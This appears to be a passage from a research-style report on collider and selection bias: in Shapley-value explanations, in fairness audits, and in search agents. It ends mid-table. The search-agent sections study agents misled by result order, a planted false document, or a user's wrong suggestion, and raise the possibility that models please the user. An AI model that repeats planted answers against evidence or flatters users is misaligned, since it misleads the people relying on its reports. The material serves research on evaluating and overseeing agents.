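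Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team game among the players. In machine learning, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction for one case and the average prediction. Suppose an auditor reveals the features of a case one at a time, in random order. A feature's score is the average change in the prediction when it is revealed:

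φ(Xj) = Σ_S w(S) · (E[Y | Xj, S] − E[Y | S])

S is the set of features already revealed, and w(S) is the probability that exactly this set comes before Xj. Every term with a non-empty S compares cases that have the same values for the features in S.

### Breakfast and diabetes

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show what can go wrong with just two features. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, against the doctor's instructions. The patient's blood glucose is

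G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate eaten, Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. C has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. Diabetes affects 15% of patients and has nothing to do with C.

For these distributions, the probability of diabetes given both features is approximately

P(Y=1 | G, C) = σ(0.4 · (G − 0.4·C − 109))

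where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The table applies this to two patients who both have a glucose value of 140. Its last two rows give the scores from the remedy that Martin and Haufe propose.

| | C = 60 | C = 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of diabetes, nothing revealed | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Probability, glucose revealed | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Probability, glucose and breakfast revealed | 0.94 | 0.005 |
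| Shapley value of glucose | +0.62 | +0.16 |
| Shapley value of breakfast | +0.16 | −0.30 |
| cc-Shapley value of glucose | +0.62 | +0.16 |
| cc-Shapley value of breakfast | 0 | 0 |

The large breakfast gets a score of −0.30, so a reader could conclude that eating more carbohydrate protects against diabetes. The score comes entirely from comparing patients with the same glucose, and breakfast on its own contributes nothing to it. Glucose is a collider because breakfast and diabetes both raise it. If a large breakfast explains a patient's high reading, the patient is less likely to have diabetes.

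This is correct as a prediction, because a doctor who learns that the patient ate a lot should be less worried by a reading of 140. But the score does not measure the effect of breakfast on any patient. If the first patient had eaten 110 instead of 60, the glucose value would have been 160 instead of 140, and the formula would still give a probability of 0.94.

### Suppressor variables

Statisticians call a feature like breakfast a suppressor variable. It has no association with the outcome, but it improves predictions by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a good model uses age to adjust the reading, and an explanation method may then list age as important.

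Other explanation methods share this problem with Shapley values. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for many popular methods on a simple problem with two features, and most of the methods gave the suppressor some importance. Deletion scores such as ROAR do not expose the mistake, because deleting a suppressor does make predictions worse. It is unclear how often this misleads people in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the effect in simulations but described its practical extent as hard to estimate.

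A suppressor can be a protected attribute such as race or sex. Suppose a work test understates the ability of one group by ten points, and a hiring model adds the ten points back. The model gives weight to group membership, but its output depends only on ability. An auditor who treated the weight as discrimination and had the attribute removed would leave the group's scores ten points too low.

### Intervening on the other features

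The remedy, cc-Shapley (for "causal context"), changes how the calculation treats the features already revealed. It doesn't look at patients who happen to have a glucose value of 140. Instead, it uses a causal model to work out what would happen if someone set glucose to 140, whatever the patient had eaten and whether or not the patient had diabetes. Each term becomes

E[Y | Xj, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

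where do(S) means setting the features in S by intervention. Setting glucose cuts the arrows that lead to it from breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast no longer carries any information about diabetes and its score is zero. The score for glucose still takes breakfast into account. Nothing in the model causes breakfast, so setting it and observing it are equivalent.

A drawback of cc-Shapley values is that, unlike ordinary Shapley values, they generally do not add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. In the table, the only non-zero score for the patient who ate 110 is +0.16 for glucose, although the predicted probability has fallen from 0.15 to 0.005. An overseer would find nothing in these scores to explain why the model considered this patient healthy.

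Martin and Haufe also constructed a case in which ordinary Shapley values reverse a real effect. In their formula, the risk of diabetes rises with body mass index (BMI), from 12% at a BMI of 25 to 27% at 35. The other features, current glucose and average blood sugar, both depend on BMI and diabetes. Ordinary Shapley values made a high BMI look protective, much as obesity seemed to protect heart patients. The cc-Shapley values correctly showed a high BMI increasing the risk.

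A broader test used 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each and measured how one feature's coefficient changed when a second feature was taken into account. Where the second feature acted almost entirely as a collider, observing it usually moved the coefficient far from its single-feature value, while intervening on it left the coefficient unchanged. An algorithm inferred the causal graphs from the data, but it relies on linear relationships and noise that is not normally distributed.

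The real-data example uses measurements of eight proteins in cells, with a causal graph from earlier research. The task is to predict the level of one protein, PKA, from the other seven. One of those seven, PKC, has a slightly positive association with PKA when considered alone. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. This is weaker evidence than the synthetic results because nobody knows the correct scores. The result also depends on the graph being right, because Martin and Haufe computed both sets of scores on data simulated from a causal model they had fitted to the measurements.

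The method's main drawback is that it requires the graph, which data alone generally cannot determine. It also assumes that no hidden factor influences two of the variables. It cannot handle images without further techniques, because a given pixel can represent different things in different images. The calculation is also slow, as it is for exact ordinary Shapley values. With 20 features, each feature has 524,288 possible sets S, and each set requires two fitted models.

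Other causal methods give different answers because they define importance differently. Do-Shapley counts a feature only if changing it would change the outcome, so breakfast and glucose both score zero. The zero for glucose is right for choosing a treatment but useless for checking a diagnosis. *FADO* (2026), which trains a neural network to estimate causal effects, also gave zero to a feature that was an effect of the outcome, while regression and ordinary Shapley values reported a strong influence.

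### Scoring one feature at a time

An auditor without a causal graph can avoid this collider bias by scoring each feature alone, as E[Y | Xj] − E[Y]. Breakfast then scores zero, because the calculation never holds glucose fixed. But a glucose value of 140 scores 0.46 for both patients, even though one almost certainly has diabetes and the other almost certainly doesn't.

Features that matter only in combination can each score zero when scored alone. Suppose Y = X1·X2, where X1 and X2 are independent fair coins with values −1 and 1. Y is 1 when the coins match and −1 when they differ, so the coins together determine Y exactly. Either coin alone leaves the two outcomes equally likely, so both single-feature scores are zero. Ordinary Shapley values and cc-Shapley values both divide the credit equally between the coins. The example is adapted from Martin and Haufe, who give the coins the values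 0 and 1. It doesn't work with those values, because Y then averages 1/4 overall and 1/2 when X1 is 1, so X1 alone gets a nonzero score.

### Matching people in a fairness audit

To test employers for discrimination, researchers send them pairs of applicants who have the same qualifications but differ in race, sex or age. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2020) examined the equivalent test for software in *Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias*, an early study of how an auditor's analysis can create a false association. In this test, the auditor gives a model two inputs that differ only in the protected attribute and reports discrimination if the outputs differ.

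In their example, a model predicts salaries for three white and three Black people, all highly educated. It predicts more than $50,000 for everyone in suburb A and less for everyone in suburb B. The matched test finds no discrimination, because two people in the same suburb always get the same prediction. But two of the three white people live in A, compared with one of the three Black people.

Xu and colleagues blame collider bias, since race and salary both influence where people live. That is true of actual salaries, but the model uses the suburb to predict salary, so the suburb is a mediator, a step on the path from race to the prediction. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) describes the same structure in Berkeley's 1973 graduate admissions. The university admitted 44% of the men and 34% of the women, but individual departments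 admitted men and women at about equal rates. Whether the overall gap counts as discrimination depends on whether the path through the mediator, here the department, is acceptable.

A model can learn collider bias from actual salaries, which can cause a false alarm. Suppose a quarter of white workers and a quarter of Black workers earn more than $50,000. The white high earners all live in suburb B, and everyone else lives in A. In A, no white worker is a high earner, but a quarter of the Black workers are. A model that learns this pattern gives a Black resident of A a 25% chance of high pay and a white resident no chance. The matched test would indicate discrimination against white people, although pay does not depend on race and the average prediction is 25% for both groups.

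Xu and colleagues propose matching people only on the causes of salary, such as education, and averaging the model's predictions over suburbs. As printed, their formula weights each suburb by its share of the whole population. In their example, these weights give both groups a 50% chance of high pay, so the new test would also find no discrimination. The groups' chances differ, at two thirds and one third, only if each group's predictions are weighted by the share of that group living in each suburb.

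They tested the method on US census records of 46,447 people and added an invented suburb to the records. The suburb raised the accuracy of four kinds of model from about 81% to 90%. With 1% of the records as audit cases, the matched test missed 26% to 44% of the cases of discrimination, and 13% to 35% of its alarms were false. The new test missed 11% to 35% of the cases, and 1% to 19% of its alarms were false.

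The misses are hard to interpret because the correct answers came from salaries in the census data, not from the models' predictions. When Xu and colleagues later rank the models by fairness, they treat the same kind of disagreement between prediction and salary as the model correcting an injustice.

### When the records are already filtered

Later research has paid more attention to how cases are selected for an audit. Binkyte and colleagues imagine a hiring audit based mainly on trade union records. In their example, liberals and people who got the job are both more likely to join a union. The records therefore include rejected liberals but few rejected conservatives, which makes employers seem biased against liberals.

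Studies of police and courts have a similar problem because they often include only people the police arrested, and the arrests may reflect discrimination. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) argues that researchers can still estimate some effects if they define the question by the timing of events. For instance, they can study how prosecutors treat people after an arrest, although they must still assume that the groups they compare are otherwise alike. There may be no choice of what to hold fixed that avoids bias. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) describes a variable that is both a collider and a confounder, so the estimate is biased whether or not researchers adjust for it.

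Auditors of language models also filter their cases. Some studies of whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer include only questions the model answered correctly. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured the effect of this filter on arithmetic problems. They changed one intermediate value in the reasoning and checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly. ZhipuAI's GLM-5.3 passed this test on 50.7% of all 1,000 problems and on 58.1% of those it had originally answered correctly. For three other models, the two rates differed by 1.6 to 6.0 percentage points, and two of these differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

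Pan and Pan do not attribute the gap to collider bias. A correct answer could be a collider here, because a model can reach one by following its reasoning or by taking a shortcut, but they detected no shortcuts in these runs. Differences in the number of steps that could be changed accounted for 43% of the gap in GLM-5.3, and the rest is unexplained.

### Explaining the model or the world

One reply to the breakfast example is that the negative score is correct. The model does lower its estimate when C rises and G stays the same, and the auditor may only want to know how the model behaves. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right kind of Shapley value depends on whether the auditor wants to explain the model or the data.

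A calculation that is true to the model fills in unrevealed features without regard to how they correlate with the revealed ones, so only features that the model uses can get a score. Chen and colleagues call this interventional, but it intervenes on the model's inputs, not on the patient as cc-Shapley does. A calculation that is true to the data takes these correlations into account, so a feature that the model never receives can also get a score.

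The model-based and data-based scores each did better in one of two tests. In the first, loan applicants wanted to lower the default risk that a model had assigned them. Changing the features that the model-based scores ranked highest lowered this risk much more than changing those that the data-based scores ranked highest. In the second, the aim was to find the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined a simulated response to a cancer drug. The data-based scores found more of them.

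The reply therefore supports audits of the model's own behavior, but not claims about the outcome it predicts. Such audits might check whether the model uses a forbidden input, which features a developer could remove, or what would change a bank's decision. Haufe and colleagues warn that changing a feature may alter the prediction without altering the outcome, so an applicant could win approval and be no more likely to repay.

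Many fairness audits need both kinds of answer. In the suburb example, a model-based score for race would be zero, correctly showing that the model ignores race, but equally educated Black and white people still get different predictions on average. Chen and colleagues point out that data-based scores can reveal this kind of indirect dependence. In the hiring example, the model-based score for group membership would not be zero, although the model treats people of equal ability equally. To tell whether either model is fair, an auditor has to know how the protected attribute relates to the other inputs and to the outcome.

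## Does a search agent's choice of documents change its conclusion?

Search agents are language models that write queries for a search engine, open some of the results and answer a question. Those sold as "deep research" tools turn what they find into a long report with citations. Unlike a rationale selector, which chooses once from a text it has in full, a search agent chooses repeatedly, and what it has just read affects what it looks for next.

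In experiments, changing the order of search results or adding a hint from the user often changed search agents' answers, even though the available documents stayed the same. This happened mostly because the agent read a one-sided sample or misjudged what it had read. Collider bias can also occur, but it distorts different conclusions.

### From query to answer

Suppose someone asks an agent whether a drug relieves back pain, and the underlying model is already inclined to answer yes. The agent may search for the drug's benefits instead of for trials of the drug. The search engine may rank favorable pages higher, and the agent may open those first and stop once a few of them agree. It may also give too little weight to any unfavorable trial it finds. The model's initial inclination can therefore affect any step from the query to the final answer.

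Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, showed how early search results affect an agent's later steps. They gave a public research agent 36 tasks, each with a fixed pool of documents it could read. They ran each task twice, once with supporting documents ranked first and once with opposing documents ranked first. Both runs began with the same query and used the same random numbers for choosing documents. By the fourth search, the queries differed in 63.9% of the pairs of runs, and the documents chosen differed in 75.0%.

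An early choice of direction matters most when a question has many plausible starting points. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined failed searches on BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts. About 78% of these went wrong while the agent was still looking for a direction, and its later searches tended to continue along the same path. On GAIA, a set of multi-step tasks for AI assistants, about 6% of failed searches went wrong at that stage.

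Zhou and colleagues then had agents explore up to five hypotheses separately and compare the evidence before settling on one. On a small version of BrowseComp, this raised one model's score from 46.7% to 60.0%. But running five ordinary searches and keeping the most confident answer gave 58.3%, so most of the gain may come from searching several times.

Test scores can also hide the influence of prior knowledge. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) warns that a model's training may cover the facts that search benchmarks ask about. An agent can then do well by confirming what it already knew, so its score is weak evidence of how it would search for something unfamiliar.

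### Correct citations in a one-sided report

Suppose the pool on the back-pain drug contains ten favorable studies and ten unfavorable ones, and the agent reads four favorable studies and one unfavorable one. It describes and cites all five accurately and concludes that most studies favor the drug. Every citation passes a citation check, because the check compares each claim only with the source cited for it and doesn't cover the fifteen unread studies. An agent that read one favorable study and four unfavorable ones could reach the opposite conclusion with equally accurate citations.

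*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) scored public search and research tools separately on balance and citations. It counted an answer to a debate question as one-sided if the answer did not include statements for both sides. GPT-5's deep research mode had the highest citation accuracy, with 79.1% of its citations supporting the statements they were attached to, but 54.7% of its answers to debate questions were one-sided.

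The search may not have caused all of these one-sided answers. Some questions were already worded to favor one side, such as one asking why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels, and the tool may have followed that wording. The score is also the same whether a tool never found the other side or found it and left it out.

A stricter check compares claims with the wider literature, since a cited source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, did this for claims from deep research reports. Of the claims in their test set that they had not deliberately falsified, 27.0% lacked support. The rate for whole reports may be lower, because they had selected claims that seemed important and risky. Such checks are hard even for experts. PhD-level specialists working alone in their own fields correctly judged only 60.8% of the claims whose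 status Huang and colleagues already knew.

### Rankings that favor a familiar answer

Many search systems use dense retrievers, neural networks that turn queries and passages into lists of numbers and rank passages by how well the lists match. These networks are built on language models, which already associate many questions with particular answers. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (*Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, 2026) tested whether retrievers rank passages higher when they contain the answer the language model associates with the question.

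One of their queries asks for the country of citizenship of a man named Mukul Roy. The recorded answer is India, and the alternative, drawn from the answers to similar questions, is Bulgaria. They first measured how strongly the model preferred India when completing a sentence about his citizenship:

x = log p(India) − log p(Bulgaria)

They then gave the retriever two passages that were identical except for the country, and measured the difference in their scores:

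y = score(citizen of India) − score(citizen of Bulgaria)

For all eight retrievers, y tended to rise with x, whereas y would not depend on x if the retrievers searched only for passages about Roy's citizenship. The correlations ranged from 0.21 for DPR, an early dense retriever, to 0.52 for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Embedding. The passage with the expected answer scored higher in 62.5% to 94.6% of cases.

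In a harder test, the expected answer appeared in a passage about something else. One passage gave Roy's citizenship as Bulgarian, and the other mentioned India only as the place where he died. The second passage does not answer the question, but the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-Embedding ranked such passages higher in 65.0% of cases, and DPR did so in 36.6%. The correlations with x were weaker in this test, from 0.13 to 0.30.

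The first pair of passages differs only in the answer, so the design isolates the answer's effect well. But a correlation of 0.52 accounts for only 27% of the variation in score differences, and one of 0.13 for less than 2%. Avigad and colleagues also used short template sentences and kept only examples in which both answers were single tokens (the units of text a model processes) and the model favored the recorded answer, so the preference rates are not estimates for ordinary searches. In the harder test, the rates also varied widely with the type of fact. The larger Qwen3 retriever never preferred the irrelevant passage for questions about diplomatic relations, but nearly always did for questions about which country something belongs to.

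Preferring India to Bulgaria is also only a minor fault if Roy is Indian. The bias does more harm when several answers are valid or the facts have changed since training. Avigad and colleagues therefore tested retrievers on real passages and QAMPARI, a dataset whose questions each have several correct answers. All eight retrievers tended to rank evidence for an answer the model had learned above evidence for equally correct answers it had not. This test is closer to real use but less controlled, since well-known answers may also have more or clearer passages written about them.

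### What the agent sees first

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, studied the whole process from query to answer. They built 1,000 small collections of documents ("worlds") about invented people and events, and tested 10 models from five companies. Because the names were new, the models could not know the answers in advance. The search engine matched keywords, so the bias of dense retrievers did not affect the results. Neither study measures how much that bias would change an agent's final answer.

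In the main test of ranking, each world had three documents that supported the right answer, two that supported a wrong one and fifteen that were irrelevant. The first page of results always showed one of each kind. Xiao and Yu swapped the positions of the right and wrong documents and left the rest of the page unchanged. Putting the wrong document first raised the rate of wrong answers in nine of the ten models, by 7.6 percentage points for GLM-5 and up to 66 for MiniMax M2.5. Claude Fable 5 gave so many empty responses that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The effect on GLM-5 was small partly because it declined to choose an answer in 89% of the runs.

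When the models received all five relevant documents in full instead of searching for them, nine of the ten showed no detectable effect of order. For these nine, the data ruled out an effect of more than 5 points in either direction. The tenth, Qwen3-Next, showed an effect of 7.5 points.

The two conditions differ in more than whether the model searches, so comparing them doesn't establish that searching makes models sensitive to order. When all five documents were in the prompt, three supported the right answer. A searching agent had only three tool calls, enough for one search and two documents, so it might see one document on each side and no majority. It also had to choose documents from short snippets. The order was also changed differently. In the full-evidence condition, Xiao and Yu put a chosen document first and shuffled the other four separately for each version. A closer comparison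 would give the models only the three documents from the first page, in full and in both orders.

An agent's earlier searches can also make it less likely to try a better approach. Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of ten unproductive search steps and checked whether they then tried a more productive line of search. Qwen3-Next did so in every run without such a record, in 87% of runs after ten irrelevant steps of similar length, and in only 23.5% after the unproductive steps. In seven other models, the unproductive steps lowered the rate by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points compared with the irrelevant steps. Whether the record was described as the model's own work or someone else's made no detectable difference in any model.

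### Stopping too soon

Stopping after a few good results is sensible if they are a fair sample of the rest, but they may not be when a website sets the order. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents in this situation. In all 50 of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the hardest tasks, it bought an acceptable product from the first of 88 pages when a better one was listed further down.

*DRNOISE* (2026) examined what agents do when they find a ready-made answer. Each of its 100 tasks requires an agent to combine scattered records, such as safety certificates and delivery dates that together identify a supplier. An agent based on GPT-5.4 solved 81 tasks. After the researchers added one ordinary-looking document that stated a wrong answer, the agent solved only 12. Its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and it found a complete set of records in 16 tasks instead of 45.

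When GPT-5.4 received all the records along with the false document, it solved 91 tasks, so it could usually tell that the document was wrong. Stopping early probably explains part of the failure, but not all of it. The agent had found at least one true record in every task, and in some runs it repeated the false answer even after retrieving records that refuted it. It also didn't always need a complete set of records, since it had solved 81 tasks while finding a complete set in only 45.

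### Starting from a wrong suggestion

In another experiment, Xiao and Yu had the user suggest a wrong answer and ask the agent to check it. Each world contained three documents for the wrong answer and three for the right one. The right answer rested on firsthand records from the time, and the wrong one on later accounts. They recorded whether counter-evidence (a document supporting the right answer) appeared in the search results and whether the agent opened it. The first three columns of figures show how many percentage points each rate fell compared with runs without a suggestion. The last column shows how accuracy changed when the agent was given the wrong suggestion but also told to look for evidence against its leading hypothesis.

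| Model | Fall in accuracy | Fall in finding counter-evidence | Fall in opening it | Change in accuracy with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | +30.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | +40.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | +23.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | −10.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | +30.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | not tested |
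| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | not tested |

Luna and Sol mostly failed to find the counter-evidence. It appeared in Luna's results in 76% of runs without a suggestion and 20.5% of runs with one. The queries explain much of this drop, since the share of queries containing the suggested name rose from 14% to 79%. A keyword search for a name returns documents that mention it, so another kind of search engine might have produced a smaller effect. Qwen3-Next usually found the counter-evidence but often did not open it.

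When given a wrong suggestion, GLM-5 found and opened the counter-evidence about as often as before, but its accuracy fell by 21 points, so its problem was in judging what it had read. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy, so a wrong suggestion does not mislead every search agent. Xiao and Yu left Fable 5 out of this comparison because it returned far more empty responses in one condition than the other.

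The experiment can't show why the suggestion worked. The models may have searched in a way that favored the suggested hypothesis, or they may have trusted the user or tried to please them. Correct suggestions raised Luna's accuracy by 30.5 points, which fits all three explanations. When the models had to state their own guess before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent. But the models knew nothing about these invented worlds, so they may not have held their guesses with much conviction. A model's firm belief about a real subject could have a stronger effect.

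### Why asking for counter-evidence is not enough

The instruction to look for evidence against the leading hypothesis helped most of the affected models that received it. Luna, Sol and Qwen3-Next became more accurate and opened counter-evidence in more runs. GLM-5's accuracy rose 30.1 points, but it opened counter-evidence only 1.5 points more often, so the instruction must have helped mainly in some other way, perhaps by making the model weigh the documents more carefully.

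MiniMax opened counter-evidence 7 points more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. A second instruction, to read at least one source for each candidate answer, lowered MiniMax's accuracy by 12.5 points and had almost no effect on Qwen3-Next. Sending an agent to the right document can't help if the agent then misjudges it. Xiao and Yu call these trials exploratory, and the results do not establish which instruction suits which model.

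*DRNOISE* also reports mixed results from changing the agent's instructions. A general instruction to verify the evidence raised the number of tasks solved from 12 to 28. Two instructions to distinguish summaries from the underlying records raised it to 67 and 64, but the researchers wrote these knowing that the false document would be a summary. A user would rarely know what form a misleading document will take.

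### Sorting runs by what the agent opened

An overseer with the agent's records may want to compare runs in which the agent opened a certain document with runs in which it did not. In the ranking experiment, when the wrong document was ranked first, Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer in the 58 runs where it opened a document supporting the right one. In the other 142 runs, it gave the wrong answer 43% of the time. This difference appears to show that opening the document prevents the error.

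But the agent decided when to open the right document. Opus 5 may have opened it in worlds where the snippets left it unsure, and that doubt may also have made it answer more carefully. The same comparison would suggest that opening the right document harms GPT-5.6 Sol, which was wrong in 69% of the 193 runs where it did so and in two of the seven where it didn't.

Comparing runs with and without a user's suggestion creates collider bias if the comparison includes only runs in which the agent opened the counter-evidence. Suppose half of the worlds are clear and half are confusing. An agent that opens the counter-evidence is right in 90% of the clear worlds and 50% of the confusing ones, whether or not the user made a suggestion. Without a suggestion, the agent opens the counter-evidence in every world and is right 70% of the time. With a wrong suggestion, it opens the counter-evidence only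 in the clear worlds. Its accuracy in those runs is 90%, so the wrong suggestion appears to have improved its judgment. Opening the counter-evidence is the collider because the suggestion and the clarity of the world both affect it, and clarity also affects the answer.

Luna's results show the same pattern. Among runs in which it opened counter-evidence, it answered wrongly in 19% without a suggestion and in 12% with a wrong suggestion. Only 41 runs are left in the second group, so the difference could be chance, but even if it isn't, it would be a mistake to read it as better judgment. The comparison is much more reliable for GLM-5 because the suggestion hardly changed how often it opened the counter-evidence. Among runs in which it did, wrong answers rose from 1% to 25%, which is more than the few missing runs can explain.

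Xiao and Yu treat their comparisons of this kind as descriptive because the agent opens documents after the experimental change. Their main comparisons include every world with usable answers under both conditions, whatever the agent opened, so this problem doesn't affect them.

### One-sided sampling or collider bias

When an agent researches a single question, its expectation is fixed. If it opens 90% of the documents that agree with that expectation and 10% of the others, 90% of the documents it opens will agree, even if the pool is evenly divided. This is ordinary one-sided sampling, like selection on Y alone in the hotel example, and not collider bias. Luna's and Sol's failures to find counter-evidence are examples, as are searches that end after the first few results.

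The same behavior produces collider bias when an overseer looks across many questions. Suppose the model's first guess is no better than a coin flip, so that half of the documents in each pool agree with it. If the agent chooses documents at the same rates as before, 90% of those it reads will agree with its first guess. The agent's selection creates this association, as the matching selector did in the hotel example, because the guess and the direction of a document are unrelated in the pools. An overseer could mistake the agreement for evidence that the model's guesses are reliable.

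Collider bias can also arise within one question if the conclusion concerns two properties of the documents. Suppose an agent tends to open studies that favor a drug and studies from well-known journals, and the two properties are unrelated in the pool. If the two preferences add up, as in the hotel program's adding selector, the studies it reads from well-known journals will favor the drug less often than those it reads from other journals. Its report could then wrongly conclude that better journals publish less favorable results, even though every citation is correct. Dense retrievers may create a similar bias, since both the right relation and the expected answer can raise a passage's score. Among the top results, passages about the wrong relation would then contain the expected answer unusually often. None of these experiments measured how often such associations reach a report.

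When GLM-5 errs after opening counter-evidence, it has misjudged a document it read, so the error is due to neither one-sided sampling nor collider bias. Statistical methods can partly correct for a one-sided sample if the overseer knows the pool of documents and how likely the agent was to read each one, but they can't correct such a misjudgment.

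## Can an overseer correct for the documents an agent did not read?

If an overseer knows how likely an agent was to open each document, the overseer can give more weight to the opened documents that were unlikely to be chosen. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, and epidemiologists used it for the COVID-19 patients in London and Denmark. It can recover the right average from one-sided searches when the pool of documents is known, but the estimate from any single search may be far off.

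### One document out of ten

Suppose the candidate pool, the fixed set of documents an agent could have read, contains ten documents about a claim. Five support it and score +1, and five oppose it and score −1, so the pool's average score is 0. The agent opens only one document. It chooses each supporting document with probability 0.16 and each opposing one with probability 0.04, so it reads a supporting document 80% of the time. The expected score of the document it reads is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

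To correct this, the overseer divides the score Y by the number of documents N times the probability p of the choice:

estimate = Y / (N · p)

A supporting document gives 1 / (10 × 0.16) = 0.625, and an opposing one gives −1 / (10 × 0.04) = −2.5. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.625 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0, the true average.

Neither estimate is very useful alone. The first is no closer to the truth than the uncorrected 0.6, and the second is outside the possible range of −1 to 1. The errors cancel only over many searches. After a hundred, the mean of the weighted estimates would usually be within 0.25 of zero, while the mean of the raw scores would be close to 0.6.

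Basu (1971), in *The Circus Example*, gives an extreme example of this weakness. A circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing only one. He plans to weigh Sambo, who is of average size, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on random selection, so they agree to give Sambo a 99% chance of being picked and divide the remaining 1% equally among the other 49. If they draw Sambo, the weighted estimate for the whole herd is 100/99 of Sambo's weight. If they draw Jumbo, the largest elephant, it is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. The estimates average out to the true total over all possible draws, but each one is far from it.

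*Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2026) discusses two ways to make such estimates more stable. The first divides by the sum of the weights instead of N, which keeps the result within the range of the observed scores but introduces a slight bias. The second, shrinkage, pulls a noisy estimate toward a steadier one.

The same weights can remove collider bias. In the hotel example, each review that had a 0.9 chance of showing its number phrase counts as 1/0.9 reviews, and each with a 0.1 chance counts as ten. The groups of 225 shown reviews and the groups of 25 then each count as 250 reviews, and the spelling no longer predicts the opinion.

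### Predicting the unread documents

Xiao and colleagues adapted this approach to search agents in a method called Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS). It starts with a predicted score m for every document in the pool, based on information available before the search. The average prediction, m̄, covers the documents that the agent never opens. Each document it does open reveals an error in the predictions, and the method weights these errors instead of the scores:

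estimate = m̄ + (1/K) · Σ (Y − m) / (N · p · s)

The sum covers the documents the agent opened, and K is the maximum number of search rounds. Again, p is the probability of choosing the document, and s is the probability that the search lasted until that round. If half of all searches stop after the first round, s is 0.5 in the second, and a document opened in the second round counts double to make up for the searches that ended.

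Suppose the predictions for the ten documents are too favorable, at 0.8 for each supporting document and −0.4 for each opposing one, so their average is 0.2 instead of 0. If the agent opens a supporting document, the estimate is 0.2 + 0.2/1.6 = 0.325. If it opens an opposing one, the estimate is 0.2 − 0.6/0.4 = −1.3. The estimate's expected value is still exactly 0, and its standard deviation falls from 1.25 without predictions to 0.65 with them.

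CESS then keeps only a fraction λ of the correction (shrinkage) and limits the result to between −1 and 1. If λ is 0.5, the two estimates become 0.26 and −0.55. Their standard deviation halves again, but their expected value is now 0.1, because shrinkage brings back half of the error in the predictions. The typical (root-mean-square) error falls from 0.65 to 0.34. Using the prediction alone would give an error of 0.2, so an overseer with only one document to learn from would do best to ignore that document.

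### When the estimate is right on average

Xiao and colleagues prove that, before shrinkage and clipping, the expected value of the estimate is the true pool average. In any round, the agent opens a document with probability p and the formula divides that document's prediction error by p, so the two cancel and every document counts equally on average. This holds even if the predictions are wrong, as long as nobody changes them during the search.

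For the theorem to apply, the logged probabilities must be the ones the search actually used, every round must have a positive chance of taking place, and every document must have a positive chance of selection in every round.

Ordinary agents don't meet these conditions. A language model that reads a page of results and opens one of them does not usually report how likely it was to open each of the others. In the experiments, separate software assigned a probability to every document and drew one at random. Where searches could end early, the software also turned the model's recommendation about stopping into a probability of 0.75 or 0.10 and made another random draw. An overseer who wants the guarantee therefore has to build it into the agent's search tool.

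The second condition also covers documents the agent has already read, so the agent must be able to draw the same document twice. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) avoid this requirement in *Active Testing*, which addresses a related problem: estimating a model's error rate from a few test cases when labelling is expensive. Their weights work even if the evaluator never picks the same case twice. If the evaluator labels every case, all the weights equal 1 and the estimate is exact. They also show that uneven selection can help when the evaluator controls it, since picking cases in proportion to their expected error can give a more precise estimate than picking uniformly at random.

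### Results with medical reviews and a public agent

Xiao and colleagues tested CESS on 200 questions from MS2, a collection of medical reviews, with about sixteen studies per question. Two language models each searched for four rounds. A study's score was the probability that it reported a significant increase in the outcome minus the probability that it reported a significant decrease. In a second test, the public agent Open Deep Research investigated 36 debatable claims from the PERSPECTRUM dataset, whose documents are labeled as supporting or opposing each claim.

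The table shows how far the estimate was, on average, from the true pool average, and how far it moved when the search tool ranked opposing documents first instead of supporting ones. The figures for the public agent use only the first two documents it selected.

| Estimate | Error, medical | Effect of order, medical | Error, public agent | Effect of order, public agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of documents read | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
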